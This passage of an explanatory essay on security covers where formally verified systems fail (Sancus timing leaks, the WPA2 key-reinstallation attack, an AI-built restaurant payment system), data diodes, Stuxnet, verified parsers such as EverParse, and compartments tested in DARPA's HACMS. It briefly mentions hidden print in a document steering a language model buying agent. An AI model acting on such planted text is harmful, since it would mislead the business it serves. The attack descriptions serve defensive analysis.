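where ≡ means that the attackers can't tell the two cases apart. If a program keeps its secret from attackers without interrupts, it also keeps it from attackers with them.

Two of the researchers who wrote the proof later helped attack it. *Mind the Gap* (Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens, 2022) compared the Sancus and VRASED implementations with their models and found numerous attacks, all of which broke properties that the designers had proved. Some exploited simple programming errors. A more sophisticated one used a device with direct access to memory to detect when an enclave was using the memory, because the device's own requests then took longer. The causes included hardware that didn't match the model, attacker abilities that the model left out, and mistakes in the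 deductions. *Beyond the Surface* (Van Bulck, 2024) reports more than 16 such mismatches and omissions.

Bognar and colleagues published patches where they could, but warned that the patches fixed individual flaws without addressing their causes. They also listed three newer designs that build on VRASED and rely on its security arguments, so the same attacks may work on these designs.

*Bridging the Gap* (Busi, Focardi and Luccio, 2024) presents a tool that runs many short programs on an exact simulation of the Sancus hardware, builds a model from the results and looks for violations of the theorem. The tool rediscovered all but one of the known mismatches and found two new ones in the latest repaired version. In the original model, every attacker can observe when an enclave resets the machine or tries to use forbidden memory, but the real hardware just restarted, and only an attacker with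 interrupts could measure when.

When the tool finds nothing, it gives a statistical guarantee. With the study's settings, there is at least a 96% chance that the learned models are good enough for the comparison to be right with at least 96% probability. The guarantee assumes randomly generated instruction sequences, but an attacker doesn't choose instructions at random.

To bring the hardware into line with the proof, the tool's developers recommended that Sancus respond to forbidden memory access with an exception, a jump to a special handler, instead of a restart. This led to the discovery that the model was wrong too. Busi, Degano and colleagues, in *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, describe an enclave program that branches on a secret and then tries to write to forbidden memory on either branch:

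| | Secret is not zero | Secret is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions after the branch | two 1-cycle instructions, then a 4-cycle forbidden write | one 6-cycle forbidden write |
| What happens without an interrupt | the exception handler starts after 6 cycles | the exception handler starts after 6 cycles |
| What happens if a timer interrupt arrives just after the branch | the interrupt handler starts first | the exception cancels the interrupt, and only the exception handler starts |

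An attacker without interrupts can't distinguish the two columns, but one with interrupts can, so the theorem was false. The proof was done without a proof assistant and mistakenly omitted the combination of an interrupt with an exception. The attack also worked on the actual hardware design.

The proposed correction makes the exception handler start a fixed 6 cycles after the forbidden write begins. In the example, the handler then starts 8 cycles after the branch if the secret is not zero and 6 cycles after it if the secret is zero, so the timing still reveals the secret, now even to attackers without interrupts. The program therefore no longer meets the theorem's condition, so the example no longer contradicts the theorem, but the programmer has to prevent the leak.

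Sancus attaches a tag to each message, which only someone with the right key can calculate, and the hardware checks incoming tags 16 bits at a time. In *Wait a Cycle*, Van Dijck, Bognar and Van Bulck found that the check stopped at the first mismatch, so an attacker who measured how long it took could guess each part separately. A tag with four 16-bit parts would take at most 4 × 65,536 = 262,144 guesses, instead of up to 2⁶⁴. They used this flaw to insert forged messages into an application. The attacker must be able to run code on the device, but all the designs they studied are meant to withstand such an attacker.

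They also examined an extension of VRASED whose authentication code had leaked in the same way. Its developers had replaced the comparison with one that always runs to the end, but the new version still took a different amount of time depending on whether the first wrong byte was too high or too low. This made the attack faster than it was before the repair, because an attacker could find each byte by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about eight guesses instead of up to 256.

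### Steps and replies missing from the model

A proof can also cover a protocol. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network that uses the WPA2 standard, the phone and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a key. The phone installs the key after the third message and starts numbering its packets. In 2005 researchers proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and confirms both parties' identities.

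In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, who is also one of the Sancus researchers, published the key-reinstallation attack. The attacker blocks the phone's last reply, so the access point sends the third message again. The phone then installs the same key a second time and restarts its numbering. WPA2 derives a stream of bits from the key and the packet number and combines it with the packet's contents. If two packets *p*₁ and *p*₂ have the same number, they share a stream *k*, and the attacker can cancel it out:

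(*p*₁ ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*p*₂ ⊕ *k*) = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. An attacker who can guess the contents of one packet can then read the other.

The attack didn't reveal the key or impersonate anyone, so both proved properties still held. The proof covered how the parties agree on a key but not when they install it. Manufacturers changed their software so that a device won't reinstall a key it is already using. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a machine-checked analysis that included key installation and packet numbers and supported the security of the repaired protocol.

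Adding the missing step is easy once someone finds it. A model of another company's service is harder to correct, because whoever wrote the model may have misunderstood the service and repeated the mistake in the tests. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, describes such a case in his own restaurant's payment system. The register, the card terminal and the payment company Finix must agree on whether a customer has paid. AI had written the payment code. Other AI agents built a model of the code and its surroundings. A model checker, which explores every state a model can reach, then tested this model against rules such as "no lost charge".

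The rules held when messages went missing and when a customer tapped a card just as staff canceled the sale. Adding further kinds of failure revealed seven gaps. In the worst one, staff cancel while the payment request is still on its way. There is nothing to cancel yet, so the request still arrives and the customer taps the card. The customer has paid, but the register shows a canceled sale and keeps no record that would let anyone recover the charge. Dubray reproduced this and two other gaps by running the real code against an emulator, a program that imitates Finix.

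He then sent the same request twice to Finix's test service. The reply identified the existing payment in a different place from where the restaurant's code looked for it, so the code's recovery procedure for duplicate requests could never run. No number of tests against the emulator would have revealed this error. The same author and AI models had produced both the emulator and the code, with the same misreading in each, so the emulator put the information where the code expected it.

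Dubray had AI agents write a patch based on a single principle, that if the program gives up on a payment that might still go through, it must leave a record of it. The model checker confirmed that the patch removed the original failures, but also showed that the patched program could mark an order as paid after a partial payment it was about to reject. A second patch fixed this, and the rules then held in all 376 reachable states. A patch like this cannot fix the failure that occurs when the restaurant's own database is down, because there is nowhere to write the record. Nor could a proof have discovered one requirement, which came from the owner. An earlier draft of the patch had issued refunds automatically, until the owner pointed out that this would in effect let every employee give refunds.

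Dubray audited his own system with models from the same family as those that wrote it, and Finix's test service may differ from the live one. His case is still useful because he reports a mistake that his method could not have caught.

### Whether flaws move or the list gets shorter

The table shows where the flaws were. The counts in different rows aren't comparable, because each group decided for itself what to count as one flaw.

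| System | In the verified part or the proof | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar (Fonseca and colleagues) | no protocol errors | 11 involving the shim layer, 2 in specifications, 3 in tools |
| CompCert (Yang and colleagues) | none in the optimization passes | 11, at least some in the front end |
| lean-zip (*Lean proved this program was correct*) | no memory errors | 1 in the runtime, 1 in the archive parser |
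| Sancus and VRASED (Bognar and colleagues and later studies) | 1 false theorem about Sancus | more than 16 mismatches and omissions, then further timing leaks |
| WPA2 key exchange | none in the proved properties | 1 omitted step |
| Restaurant payments (Dubray) | rules held under ordinary failures | 7 gaps in handling other failures, 1 misread reply |

Most of the flaws in the verified systems were at the boundary, where outsiders' data arrives. It is misleading to say that verification drove them there, because unverified systems have boundary flaws too. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used distributed systems without proofs. Among 555 bugs they counted 17 in communication, 8 in crash recovery and 21 in logs and snapshots, the same areas in which Verdi and Chapar failed. They also found 12 in the protocols, with at least one in each system. Verification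 seems to have removed the protocol errors but not the other kinds.

Verification adds flaws in its own tools and specifications, but these usually do harm only if they hide an error in the program. Suppose a component has a 10% chance of containing a serious error, and the specification and tools have a 5% chance of missing it. If the two are independent, the chance that an error survives is 0.5%. They were not independent in the restaurant's emulator, where the same misunderstanding produced both the error and the test that missed it.

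Some evidence suggests that the remaining list gets shorter with work. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three distributed systems, and Fonseca and colleagues found no shim bugs in it. Its developers had proved, for example, that every message fits into a network packet. Verdi crashed because nobody had checked this for its messages. The 16 bugs occurred in interfaces that typically had only a few hundred lines of code, and the team's testing kit for these interfaces detects 13 of the bugs.

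Sancus is the main evidence on the other side, because each round of repairs or closer study uncovered another problem. Most of those problems involved timing, which is hard to specify completely and which Spectre also exploits. A timing leak can compromise integrity as well as confidentiality, as when the leak in the tag check let attackers forge messages.

These studies can't show how much safer verification makes a system. They cover about ten systems, many of them research prototypes, and where they found no errors, the search had lasted eight months or 19 hours. Fonseca and colleagues stress that the four unverified distributed systems are not a fair comparison. Those systems had far more features and users, and their bugs came from public reports instead of a deliberate search. Nobody ran lean-zip's 105.8 million tests on an unverified ZIP program for comparison. The choice of systems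 may also exaggerate the number of flaws, since a team that finds none has less to publish. But most of the searchers were small academic teams, and a well-funded attacker might find more.

The studies are better evidence of where a capable attacker would look. Someone attacking lean-zip would start with the archive parser and the runtime, because studying the decompression code would gain them little. Defenders can concentrate on the same components. They could verify the parser next, and one repair to the runtime protects every Lean program that installs it. Timing leaks on small processors are also becoming easier to manage. Van Bulck describes a tool that generates every instruction such a processor can execute, measures what each one leaks and passes the results to a compiler that evens out the timing of branches. But a large commercial processor has many more features that affect timing,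 and its manufacturer keeps much of the design secret.

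## Isolation and small verified interfaces

One way to reduce the danger from flaws at the boundary is to let in less data from outsiders. The most closed systems have no connection to the outside. Slightly more open systems have a link that carries data in only one direction, or one that accepts a few fixed messages. More open systems accept simple files, and the most open accept any document or program. Optimists argue that a system can do useful work near the closed end of this range, where its owner can check everything an outsider could send.

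### Air gaps and one-way links

A system has an air gap if no network connects it to the outside. An outsider then can't send it packets, control malware inside it, or receive stolen data over the internet. But people can still carry in files, laptops and spare parts. In Manadhata and Wing's terms, a memory stick is a data item that both the system and the attacker can use, so the attack surface is smaller but not empty.

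A data diode passes data in only one direction. A typical design has a light source at one end of a fiber and a light detector at the other, so no software error can reverse the flow. The direction of flow determines whether the diode protects a system from incoming attacks or prevents its data from leaking out.

| Link | What it blocks | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | network traffic in both directions | get someone to carry in a file or device |
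| Diode pointing outward | commands and malformed messages from outside | read whatever the system sends out |
| Diode pointing inward | the escape of secrets over the link | send in harmful data |

The grain service could install an outward diode at a silo, so the office sees the gauge readings but nobody can reach the silo's controller through the link. An owner who needs traffic both ways can install two diodes, with separate checks on each path. GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, notes that this makes it much harder for an attacker to use one path both to launch an attack and to take information out.

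Many internet protocols can't cross a data diode, which carries data in only one direction, because the sender waits for acknowledgments. A computer on the near side therefore acts as the endpoint of the sender's connection, and another on the far side starts a new one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists this protocol termination among the uses of diodes. Termination keeps an attacker's malformed packet headers out of the protected network, but the contents of the message still get through.

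A diode is stricter than a firewall rule that allows only outgoing connections. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, by Britain's NCSC and partners in six other countries, recommends such rules for industrial sites because they leave no open port for outsiders to probe. But replies still come back over the connection, and a hostile or compromised system at the other end controls what they contain.

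### What isolation costs

The same guidance lists real-time analytics, predictive maintenance, and remote monitoring and administration as benefits of connecting industrial sites. With an outward diode, the grain service can still monitor the silo remotely but has to send someone there to change a setting, while with an air gap it has to send someone to read the gauge as well.

An air gap makes a machine harder to reach, but it also makes updates harder to install, which can leave the machine easier to compromise if someone does reach it. If each update requires a visit, the owner may put it off, and the NCSC warns that a device its owner chooses not to update becomes effectively obsolete. Low-skilled attackers can then cause severe damage if they reach it. Even antivirus software on an isolated network needs regular updates from outside, according to the vendor brochure *Secure UK government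 networks & systems*.

The NCSC suggests connecting some systems only when necessary. A silo that goes online for two hours a month is reachable about 0.3% of the time. That protects it against an attacker who scans the internet at random, but not against one who has corrupted the update it goes online to fetch.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, crossed air gaps on files that people needed for their work. Its target was an industrial site, probably in Iran, where small computers called programmable logic controllers ran the machinery. Engineers typically program such controllers from Windows computers that are on no network. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* reconstructs a likely route, which the security firm labels as speculation based on the worm's technical features:

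1. The attackers infected computers at organizations connected with the target, perhaps through a contractor. Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organizations, all with a presence in Iran.
2. The worm spread through local networks. It also copied itself onto removable drives and into project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program the controllers.
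3. Someone took a drive or a project file to a computer with no network connection. The worm ran when the engineer opened the project, or ran automatically from the drive through a flaw in Windows.
4. The worm changed the program on the controller and hid the change from anyone who inspected it.

Isolation did make the attack take more work. The attackers couldn't count on sending orders to the final computer, so they had to build everything into the worm in advance. Symantec estimates that this took five to ten core developers about six months, along with many other people and a copy of the target's equipment for testing. The worm also spread far beyond its target, which helped lead to its discovery. By late September 2010, it had reached about 100,000 computers.

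Fixing the flaws in Windows would not have been enough to stop Stuxnet. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* describes an earlier version that exploited no Windows flaws and spread only through infected Step 7 project archives, which engineers passed to each other on drives or by email. A site that reprograms its controllers has to bring in project files, and the project format could carry code that ran when the file was opened.

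Tofino's *How Stuxnet Spreads* concludes that it is unrealistic to assume an air gap between industrial control systems and a company's office network. This is convincing as a description of ordinary sites in 2010, but it doesn't show that every site must accept files as powerful as Step 7 projects. A controller that had a fixed program and accepted only new settings within a safe range would have given the worm much less to exploit.

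### Building a small verified interface

An owner who wants to accept some data can put a guard at the boundary, which is a small program or chip that all incoming data must pass through. The owner builds the guard in five steps.

1. Choose a simple format, for the reasons that LangSec gives.
2. Write a description of the format that machines can read, down to the individual bits.
3. Generate the parser from the description, together with proofs that it follows the description.
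4. Reject every message that doesn't fit, without trying to repair it.
5. Build a new message from the values the parser extracted, and pass on only that.

The fourth step excludes a common practice called input sanitization, in which a program removes suspicious pieces from a message and keeps the rest. Bratus warns in *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design* that attackers can use it to turn harmless input into harmful input. For example, a filter that deletes the word "refund" turns "refrefundund" into "refund".

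The fifth step protects against disagreements between parsers. If someone sends the earlier payment request with two amounts, a guard that rebuilds the message writes only the one it checked, so the executor never sees the other. This works if a rebuilt message always keeps its meaning, which for every value *v* requires

parse(serialize(*v*)) = *v*,

where "serialize" turns a value into bytes.

Accepting messages only from known partners doesn't remove the need for a good parser. As Bratus points out, a program has to parse a message before it can find the signature in it. A stranger whose message would fail the signature check can therefore still exploit a flaw in the parser.

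### EverParse in Windows

EverParse, from Microsoft Research, is the most widely deployed tool of this kind in the published literature. *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that reads format descriptions written in the 3D language and produces parsers in C, the language of most operating systems. A description can include conditions that link fields. For example, an order might state a minimum quantity, *a*, and a maximum, *b*, which must be at least *n* tonnes higher. A programmer might write this condition as *b* − *a* ≥ *n*. But the fields can't hold negative numbers, so if *a* is larger than *b*, the subtraction wraps around to an enormous number and the bad order passes. EverParse won't generate a parser until the programmer first requires *a* ≤ *b*.

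The tool proves four things about the C code it generates:

- It never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use.
- Its arithmetic never overflows.
- It accepts every message that fits the description and no others.
- It reads each byte at most once.

The last property matters when the sender and receiver share memory. Without it, a hostile sender could change a value after the parser had checked it but before the program used it.

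Microsoft's main use of EverParse is in Hyper-V, which runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. In a cloud data center, those machines may belong to strangers, one of whom could use a malformed packet to take control of the whole computer. Microsoft used EverParse to replace the handwritten parsers in Hyper-V's Virtual Switch, which passes network traffic between the virtual machines and the outside. EverParse generated more than 23,000 lines of C in 82 seconds from just over 5,000 lines of description covering four protocols. The new parsers were allowed to slow the switch by at most 2%, and in some configurations they were slightly faster than the old ones.

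A separate team at Microsoft tested the result with fuzzers and found no bugs in the parsing code. Several fuzzers stopped being useful because the new parsers rejected all their input, so none of it reached the code behind the parsers. The parsers now check every network packet that passes through Hyper-V in Windows 10, Windows 11 and the Azure cloud, according to *EverParse*, a talk Ramananandro gave to internet engineers. Other parts of Windows networking also use the tool.

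This is strong evidence that verified parsers are practical in a fast, heavily used product with old and awkward formats. It is weaker evidence about how many break-ins they prevent, because Microsoft has kept the details of its security reviews private. The proofs don't cover the rest of the Virtual Switch or show that the description is right. Writing the description was the slow part, because some of the formats were proprietary and had changed over many years, and engineers had to discover the rules as they went. *3DGen* (2024) puts the time at 18 months.

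*3DGen* uses AI agents to draft descriptions from the published standards for network protocols, then compares the resulting parser with an existing one on automatically generated test packets. That should save a lot of time. But if the old parser has a mistake, a new parser that agrees with it will have the same mistake. Ramananandro says people still have to review the descriptions.

### A thousand messages, or a billion

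A small enough interface may not need a parser generator. Say a silo's controller accepts four commands, each with a number from 0 to 255: load that many tonnes onto a truck, set the fan speed, set the dryer's temperature, or report a sensor's reading. There are 4 × 256 = 1,024 possible messages. If the controller remembers nothing between messages, an engineer can send all 1,024 to the real machine and check each response.

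If it remembers the last three messages, counting the current one, its response may depend on any of

1,024³ = 1,073,741,824

sequences. A simulator that ran a million tests a second would need about 18 minutes. The real controller, at 100 messages a second, would need about four months. With twice as many commands and two-byte numbers instead of one-byte numbers, the simulator would need about 4,600 years.

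Making the controller forget everything isn't safe either. Two valid orders to load 30 tonnes each would overload a truck that can carry 40. To prevent this, the controller needs to remember only the truck's current load, a whole number of tonnes from 0 to 40. That gives 41 × 1,024 = 41,984 combinations of load and message (leaving aside how the controller learns that a new truck has arrived). If the controller responds correctly in each case and always ends with a load in the permitted range, it responds correctly to every sequence of messages, however long. The number of possible states therefore matters more than the number of messages received. The test is complete only if there is no hidden state, such as the processor state that Anna Lyons found outside seL4's model.

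Defining a command's values relative to a safe range can also make the command safer. *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, from the data diode maker Waterfall Security, suggests telling a machine to heat a drum to the 73% point of its safe range instead of to 352 °C. If the silo's controller treats 0 as the coolest safe dryer temperature and 255 as the hottest, no valid message can set it to overheat the grain.

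This is not possible for a general document format. A 1,000-byte file has 256¹⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, a number with more than 2,400 digits, and most documents are far longer. To be sure that a program handles all of them, an owner needs a proof, which requires a precise definition of the format.

### Complex documents

The standard for PDF, the usual format for contracts and invoices, is about 1,000 pages long and has over 70 essential references to other documents, many of which have long reference lists of their own. DARPA (2023) used PDF as the main test of Safe Documents, or SafeDocs, a research program that began in 2018. The program aimed to define existing formats precisely, find simpler and safer subsets, and generate parsers for them.

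The researchers filed 117 corrections to remove ambiguities from the PDF standard, and the standards body had approved solutions to 88 of them by June 2023. The program also produced the Arlington PDF Model, a definition of PDF's data objects that people and machines can read, and a collection of about eight million real PDF files for testing. These results are substantial but fall well short of a proven parser for all of PDF. DaeDaLus, one of the program's parser generators, aims to produce memory-safe code but doesn't come with a formal proof, according to *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025).

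A PDF can also contain objects inside other objects to any depth. The version of EverParse in the Virtual Switch didn't support such recursive formats, and its developers were wary of them because a hostile sender could nest objects deeply enough to exhaust the receiver's memory. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* extends EverParse's approach to CBOR, a compact recursive data format. Recursion alone is therefore no longer a barrier, although CBOR is a far smaller format than PDF.

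DARPA's flyer *SafeDocuments (SafeDocs) Program* (2025) claims, without citing a study, that deploying the tools now would eliminate 80% of vulnerabilities in software that takes in data. Momot and colleagues' estimate for OpenSSL was not much lower, but they too advocated the approach.

The PDF Association, which took part in the program, reports that 20% of existing PDF files contain features newer than the version of PDF they declare. A guard that held every file to its declared version would reject these files, most of which come from honest senders.

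### Rebuilding untrusted files

Another approach is to accept the complex file but never let it reach the protected system. In an older design from the NCSC, known as transform and verify, the grain service would handle a scanned contract as follows:

1. A computer outside the boundary opens the PDF and converts each page into a bitmap, a plain grid of colored dots.
2. It sends the bitmap through an inward data diode.
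3. A verifier checks that the file has the right header, dimensions and length, and rejects it otherwise.
4. The protected system receives the bitmap and never sees the PDF.

The converter needs a full PDF parser and may have many flaws. An attacker who takes control of it can still send only bitmaps, because the verifier blocks everything else. The verifier is simple enough to build in hardware. Glasswall, which sells such systems, uses a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the owner configures for one task. Oakdoor's *Enabling Secure Browse Down* describes a product that admits only verified bitmaps.

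This design would have stopped an attack like the one on iMessage from reaching the protected system, because the computer built by the malicious image would have run on the converter. But the design doesn't make the contents trustworthy. A captured converter can change the price in the contract and send a valid picture of the altered page. And if the grain service gives the picture to a language model, the tiny print requesting early payment will still be there.

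The NCSC is moving away from relying on a guard alone. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) says that protecting a link between two networks takes more than a single appliance. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the agency is phasing out its older import and export designs in favor of a series of functions that gradually build confidence in the data. The agency's stated reasons include more capable attackers and the use of AI to discover weaknesses.

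### Harm through a correct guard

Even with a flawless guard, an outsider can send any message the format permits. A rival could place valid orders for the grain service's entire stock at harvest time and then cancel them. The timing of messages is also an input, which the count of 1,024 leaves out. Someone who switched the silo's fan on and off ten times a second might burn out the motor without sending an invalid command.

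The message format can rule out some of these harms. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) uses EverParse to write an organization's access rules into the format description, so that any message that parses is by construction an authorized request. The grain service could similarly make a payment above $10,000 impossible to express. This works well for rules about a single message, but it doesn't help when an authorized customer acts in bad faith or when many individually acceptable messages cause harm together.

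Formats also tend to grow after the proof is finished. A customer wants a comment field, then attachments, and each addition seems small compared with the business it brings in. A verified parser makes these additions safer because the owner can regenerate it from the new format description. But the parser doesn't limit what the new fields can make the rest of the service do, so the owner has to check that code again.

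Other parties may refuse to use a narrow format. Waterfall Security admits that most industrial sites must use the protocols their suppliers provide. The owner can put a translator outside the boundary, like the PDF converter, to turn a partner's elaborate messages into the narrow format. This keeps malformed data out, but the owner depends on the translator to preserve the meaning of every message, and anything the narrow format can't express is lost.

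The guard runs on hardware that nobody has proved correct. EverParse's code in Windows also depends on a C compiler and shares a kernel with a lot of unverified software. A dedicated chip avoids the shared kernel, and separately testing every case on the finished chip would check the hardware as well as the design. But the result would hold only for the temperatures, voltages and chip ages tested. An attacker who can send only ten-bit messages will have trouble exploiting these gaps, which is a large part of why a small interface is valuable.

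### Which activities can be narrow

Parsing loses the least, because a parser proven correct can check the form of the input wherever the parties can agree on a simple format. Most of the remaining work is writing the description of that format.

A sensor's digital interface can also be narrow, because a gauge only needs to send a number. A data diode at the silo, which lets data out but not in, suits this well. But no data format can stop a thief from causing a false reading at the gauge itself, and using fewer sensors to reduce exposure would leave the owner with less evidence about whether a reading is true.

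Systems can interoperate through a narrow interface when the task is fixed, as with balance requests to a bank. The interface gets harder to keep narrow when partners keep adding services, and a partner with more bargaining power may decide the format.

The update interface is the hardest to narrow, because an update is meant to change what the system does. OPSWAT, another security vendor, says the size and structure of firmware bundles can make them impossible to inspect with traditional tools. But some updates don't need to be programs. Raising the grain service's price limit from $210 to $220 takes one number, and the service could accept such changes through a tiny interface and reserve full updates for rare occasions.

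Trading falls in between. Standard lots of wheat at a stated price fit a fixed form, and many markets already work this way. A negotiation over unusual terms doesn't, because its value to each side lies in hearing something it didn't anticipate. If contracts outside the fixed form earn the grain service $300,000 a year, it would lose that income by refusing to read letters. Under the earlier spending limits, a rival who deceived the buying agent could cost the service at most $10,000 a day. The service would still gain by reading letters if attacks were rare and it could detect and stop each one within a few days.

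## Dividing a system into compartments

A grain service that reads letters will sometimes read a hostile one, and an attacker may take over the program that reads it. How much the owner loses depends on what that program is allowed to do. Designers who divide a system into compartments expect to lose a compartment occasionally, and try to ensure that losing any one of them does little harm. They dispute the premise that some unavoidable flaw gives an attacker access to something valuable.

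*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the guiding principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the rights they need for their job. In the grain service, the map program needs addresses and road data, the letter reader needs the letters and a way to pass on what it finds, and only the payment program needs the key the bank recognizes. If all three were parts of one large program, a flaw in the code that draws maps could give an attacker the key.

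A list of rights restricts a captured program only if some mechanism enforces it. *SoK: Software Compartmentalization*, a 2024 review of 211 research efforts and 61 deployed programs, therefore counts both the policy and its runtime enforcement as parts of any compartmentalization. The enforcement mechanism is part of the trusted computing base and differs between designs.

### What enforces the division

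The simplest way to divide a system is to put each part on its own machine. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) proposed treating a secure system as if it were built this way even when it runs on one computer. A separation kernel makes each compartment behave like a separate machine and lets information pass between compartments only along known communication lines. Such kernels usually rely on the processor's memory hardware. Each compartment has its own set of memory addresses, and a table that only the kernel can change maps them to physical locations. If the map program's table has no entry for the payment program's memory, the map program has no address for it.

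Web browsers routinely run code from strangers, so they confine it in sandboxes, which are compartments for untrusted code. A modern browser typically runs a web page's code in a separate process with very few rights. The operating system's kernel enforces this division, so an attacker who takes over that process still can't open the user's files without help from a more privileged process.

Software fault isolation can also confine code, without help from the kernel. Suppose a sandbox occupies memory addresses 4,096 to 8,191. Before every read or write, the compiler inserts instructions that divide the address by 4,096, keep the remainder and add 4,096. If an attacker makes the program write to address 10,000, the remainder is 1,808 and the write goes to address 5,904, inside the sandbox. The code stays confined as long as it cannot skip the added instructions, which the compiler or a separate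 checker has to ensure.

CHERI is a processor design that enforces compartments in hardware. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is just a number representing a memory address, so a program can make a pointer from any number. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities. A capability contains an address, the limits of the region it covers, the permitted uses, and a hidden tag that marks it as genuine. A program can narrow a capability but not widen it, and if the program overwrites one with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and the capability stops working. A compartment can therefore reach only the memory covered by the capabilities it has been given. The region can be as small as one byte, whereas a kernel's table protects whole pages, which are often 4,096 bytes. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2023)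 describes the technology as promising but still a research prototype, and notes that existing programs need changes to benefit fully.

### The HACMS program

DARPA tested compartments on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which ran for three 18-month phases. Its two aircraft were a small commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. From the second phase on, the program tested designs in which each aircraft had a flight computer, which kept it stable and on course, and a mission computer, which handled the camera and communicated with the ground.

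The program began by giving a red team, a group of professional security testers, six weeks to attack the original vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the testers connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers were confident that the Little Bird helicopter was immune to such attacks. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that the testers compromised it within an hour through configuration and memory errors involving other firms' components. They could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose.

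*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* gives a simplified account of how Boeing's engineers rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer around seL4, the microkernel with machine-checked proofs.

1. They moved all the existing software, still running on Linux, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This didn't make it any safer, but it prepared for the next step.
2. They split the software into compartments for ground communication, camera-based navigation and the network, and allowed only the necessary messages between them.
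3. They rewrote the communication, encryption and mission-management parts to run directly on seL4, in a language called Ivory that rules out memory errors. The camera and Wi-Fi software stayed on Linux.
4. They examined what an attacker could do from each compartment. One who captured the network compartment could alter or inject packets, but encryption would expose the changes. One who captured the camera compartment could send false data to the mission manager, which checks what it receives.

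The testers returned after each phase. They had the source code and design documents throughout, and Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they also attended design meetings.

| Test | What the testers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | six weeks and full documentation | They took over both aircraft. |
| After Phase 1, quadcopter | six weeks, wireless attacks only | They couldn't break in. |
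| After Phase 2, both aircraft | six weeks, plus administrator rights in the camera compartment | They couldn't break in remotely or get out of the compartment. |
| Phase 3, Little Bird in flight | an infected USB device and hostile camera software already on board | They compromised some subsystems but didn't affect safe flight. |

The Phase 1 result provides little evidence about compartments, because the quadcopter did not yet run seL4. Its developers had written about 80,000 lines of new code in a safer style and made it reject every unauthenticated or malformed message. The Phase 2 test is much more informative. DARPA assumed that the Linux software in the camera compartment had already failed, gave the testers administrator rights there, and tested only whether the failure would spread. In one test, the testers attacked from that compartment during flight and destroyed the camera application,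 but everything needed for flight kept working.

The Little Bird flew from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, in February 2017. In one attack, a maintenance device plugged into a USB socket carried a virus that tried to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. In the other, hostile camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace. Both attacks failed against the final software. DARPA was confident enough to run the test with at least one pilot on board. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says that a safety pilot was on board and didn't touch the controls, while DARPA describes two test pilots at the controls.

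The testers' final report found no memory corruption or breach of isolation in the verified components they assessed. It called the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack", and several forms were outside the test:

- **Hardware.** The program assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded physical attacks. The infected USB device in the last phase was a limited exception.
- **Jamming.** Anyone with a strong enough transmitter can block the radio link, and the aircraft could only respond by following a plan made in advance.
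- **A stolen identity.** Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorized operator may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft. They saw no straightforward remedy if an attacker took over the operator's identity.
- **Cryptography and timing.** The designers assumed strong encryption, and seL4's proofs do not cover leaks through timing.

The Little Bird's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without proofs like those for seL4. The designers accepted this because outsiders could reach the flight computer only through the mission computer, so its safety depended on that computer's compartments. The argument connecting the seL4 proofs to the security of the whole aircraft was informal.

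This is still impressive evidence. The same kind of testers who needed an hour to compromise the original helicopter failed in six weeks, even with the source code and a captured compartment. DARPA says nobody has hacked the system since, including in a challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON. But the helicopter can fly without its camera. The grain service would depend more on its letter reader, because the rest of the business acts on what the reader reports.

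### Three barriers and a shared flaw

Suppose an attacker must get through three barriers to reach the bank key: the letter reader's sandbox, the wall around the contract database and the wall around the payment program. Each has a 10% chance of failing during a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that all three run on the same kernel, and there is a 2% chance that it contains a flaw that opens every barrier at once. The chance of losing the key becomes

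0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098, or about 2.1%.

The shared flaw makes the loss about 21 times as likely. A fourth barrier of the same kind would reduce the total only from 2.10% to 2.01%, but halving the chance of the shared flaw would reduce it to 1.1%. The owner should therefore work on the kernel before adding more barriers. In a related principle, Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimize the mechanisms that several users share and depend on.

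Compartments often share a point of failure. One administrator's password may open every compartment, or one update server may supply all of them. Steffenson, in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* (2026), cites Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. Operating systems and browsers enforce most sandboxes, so one flaw may open compartments on millions of machines.

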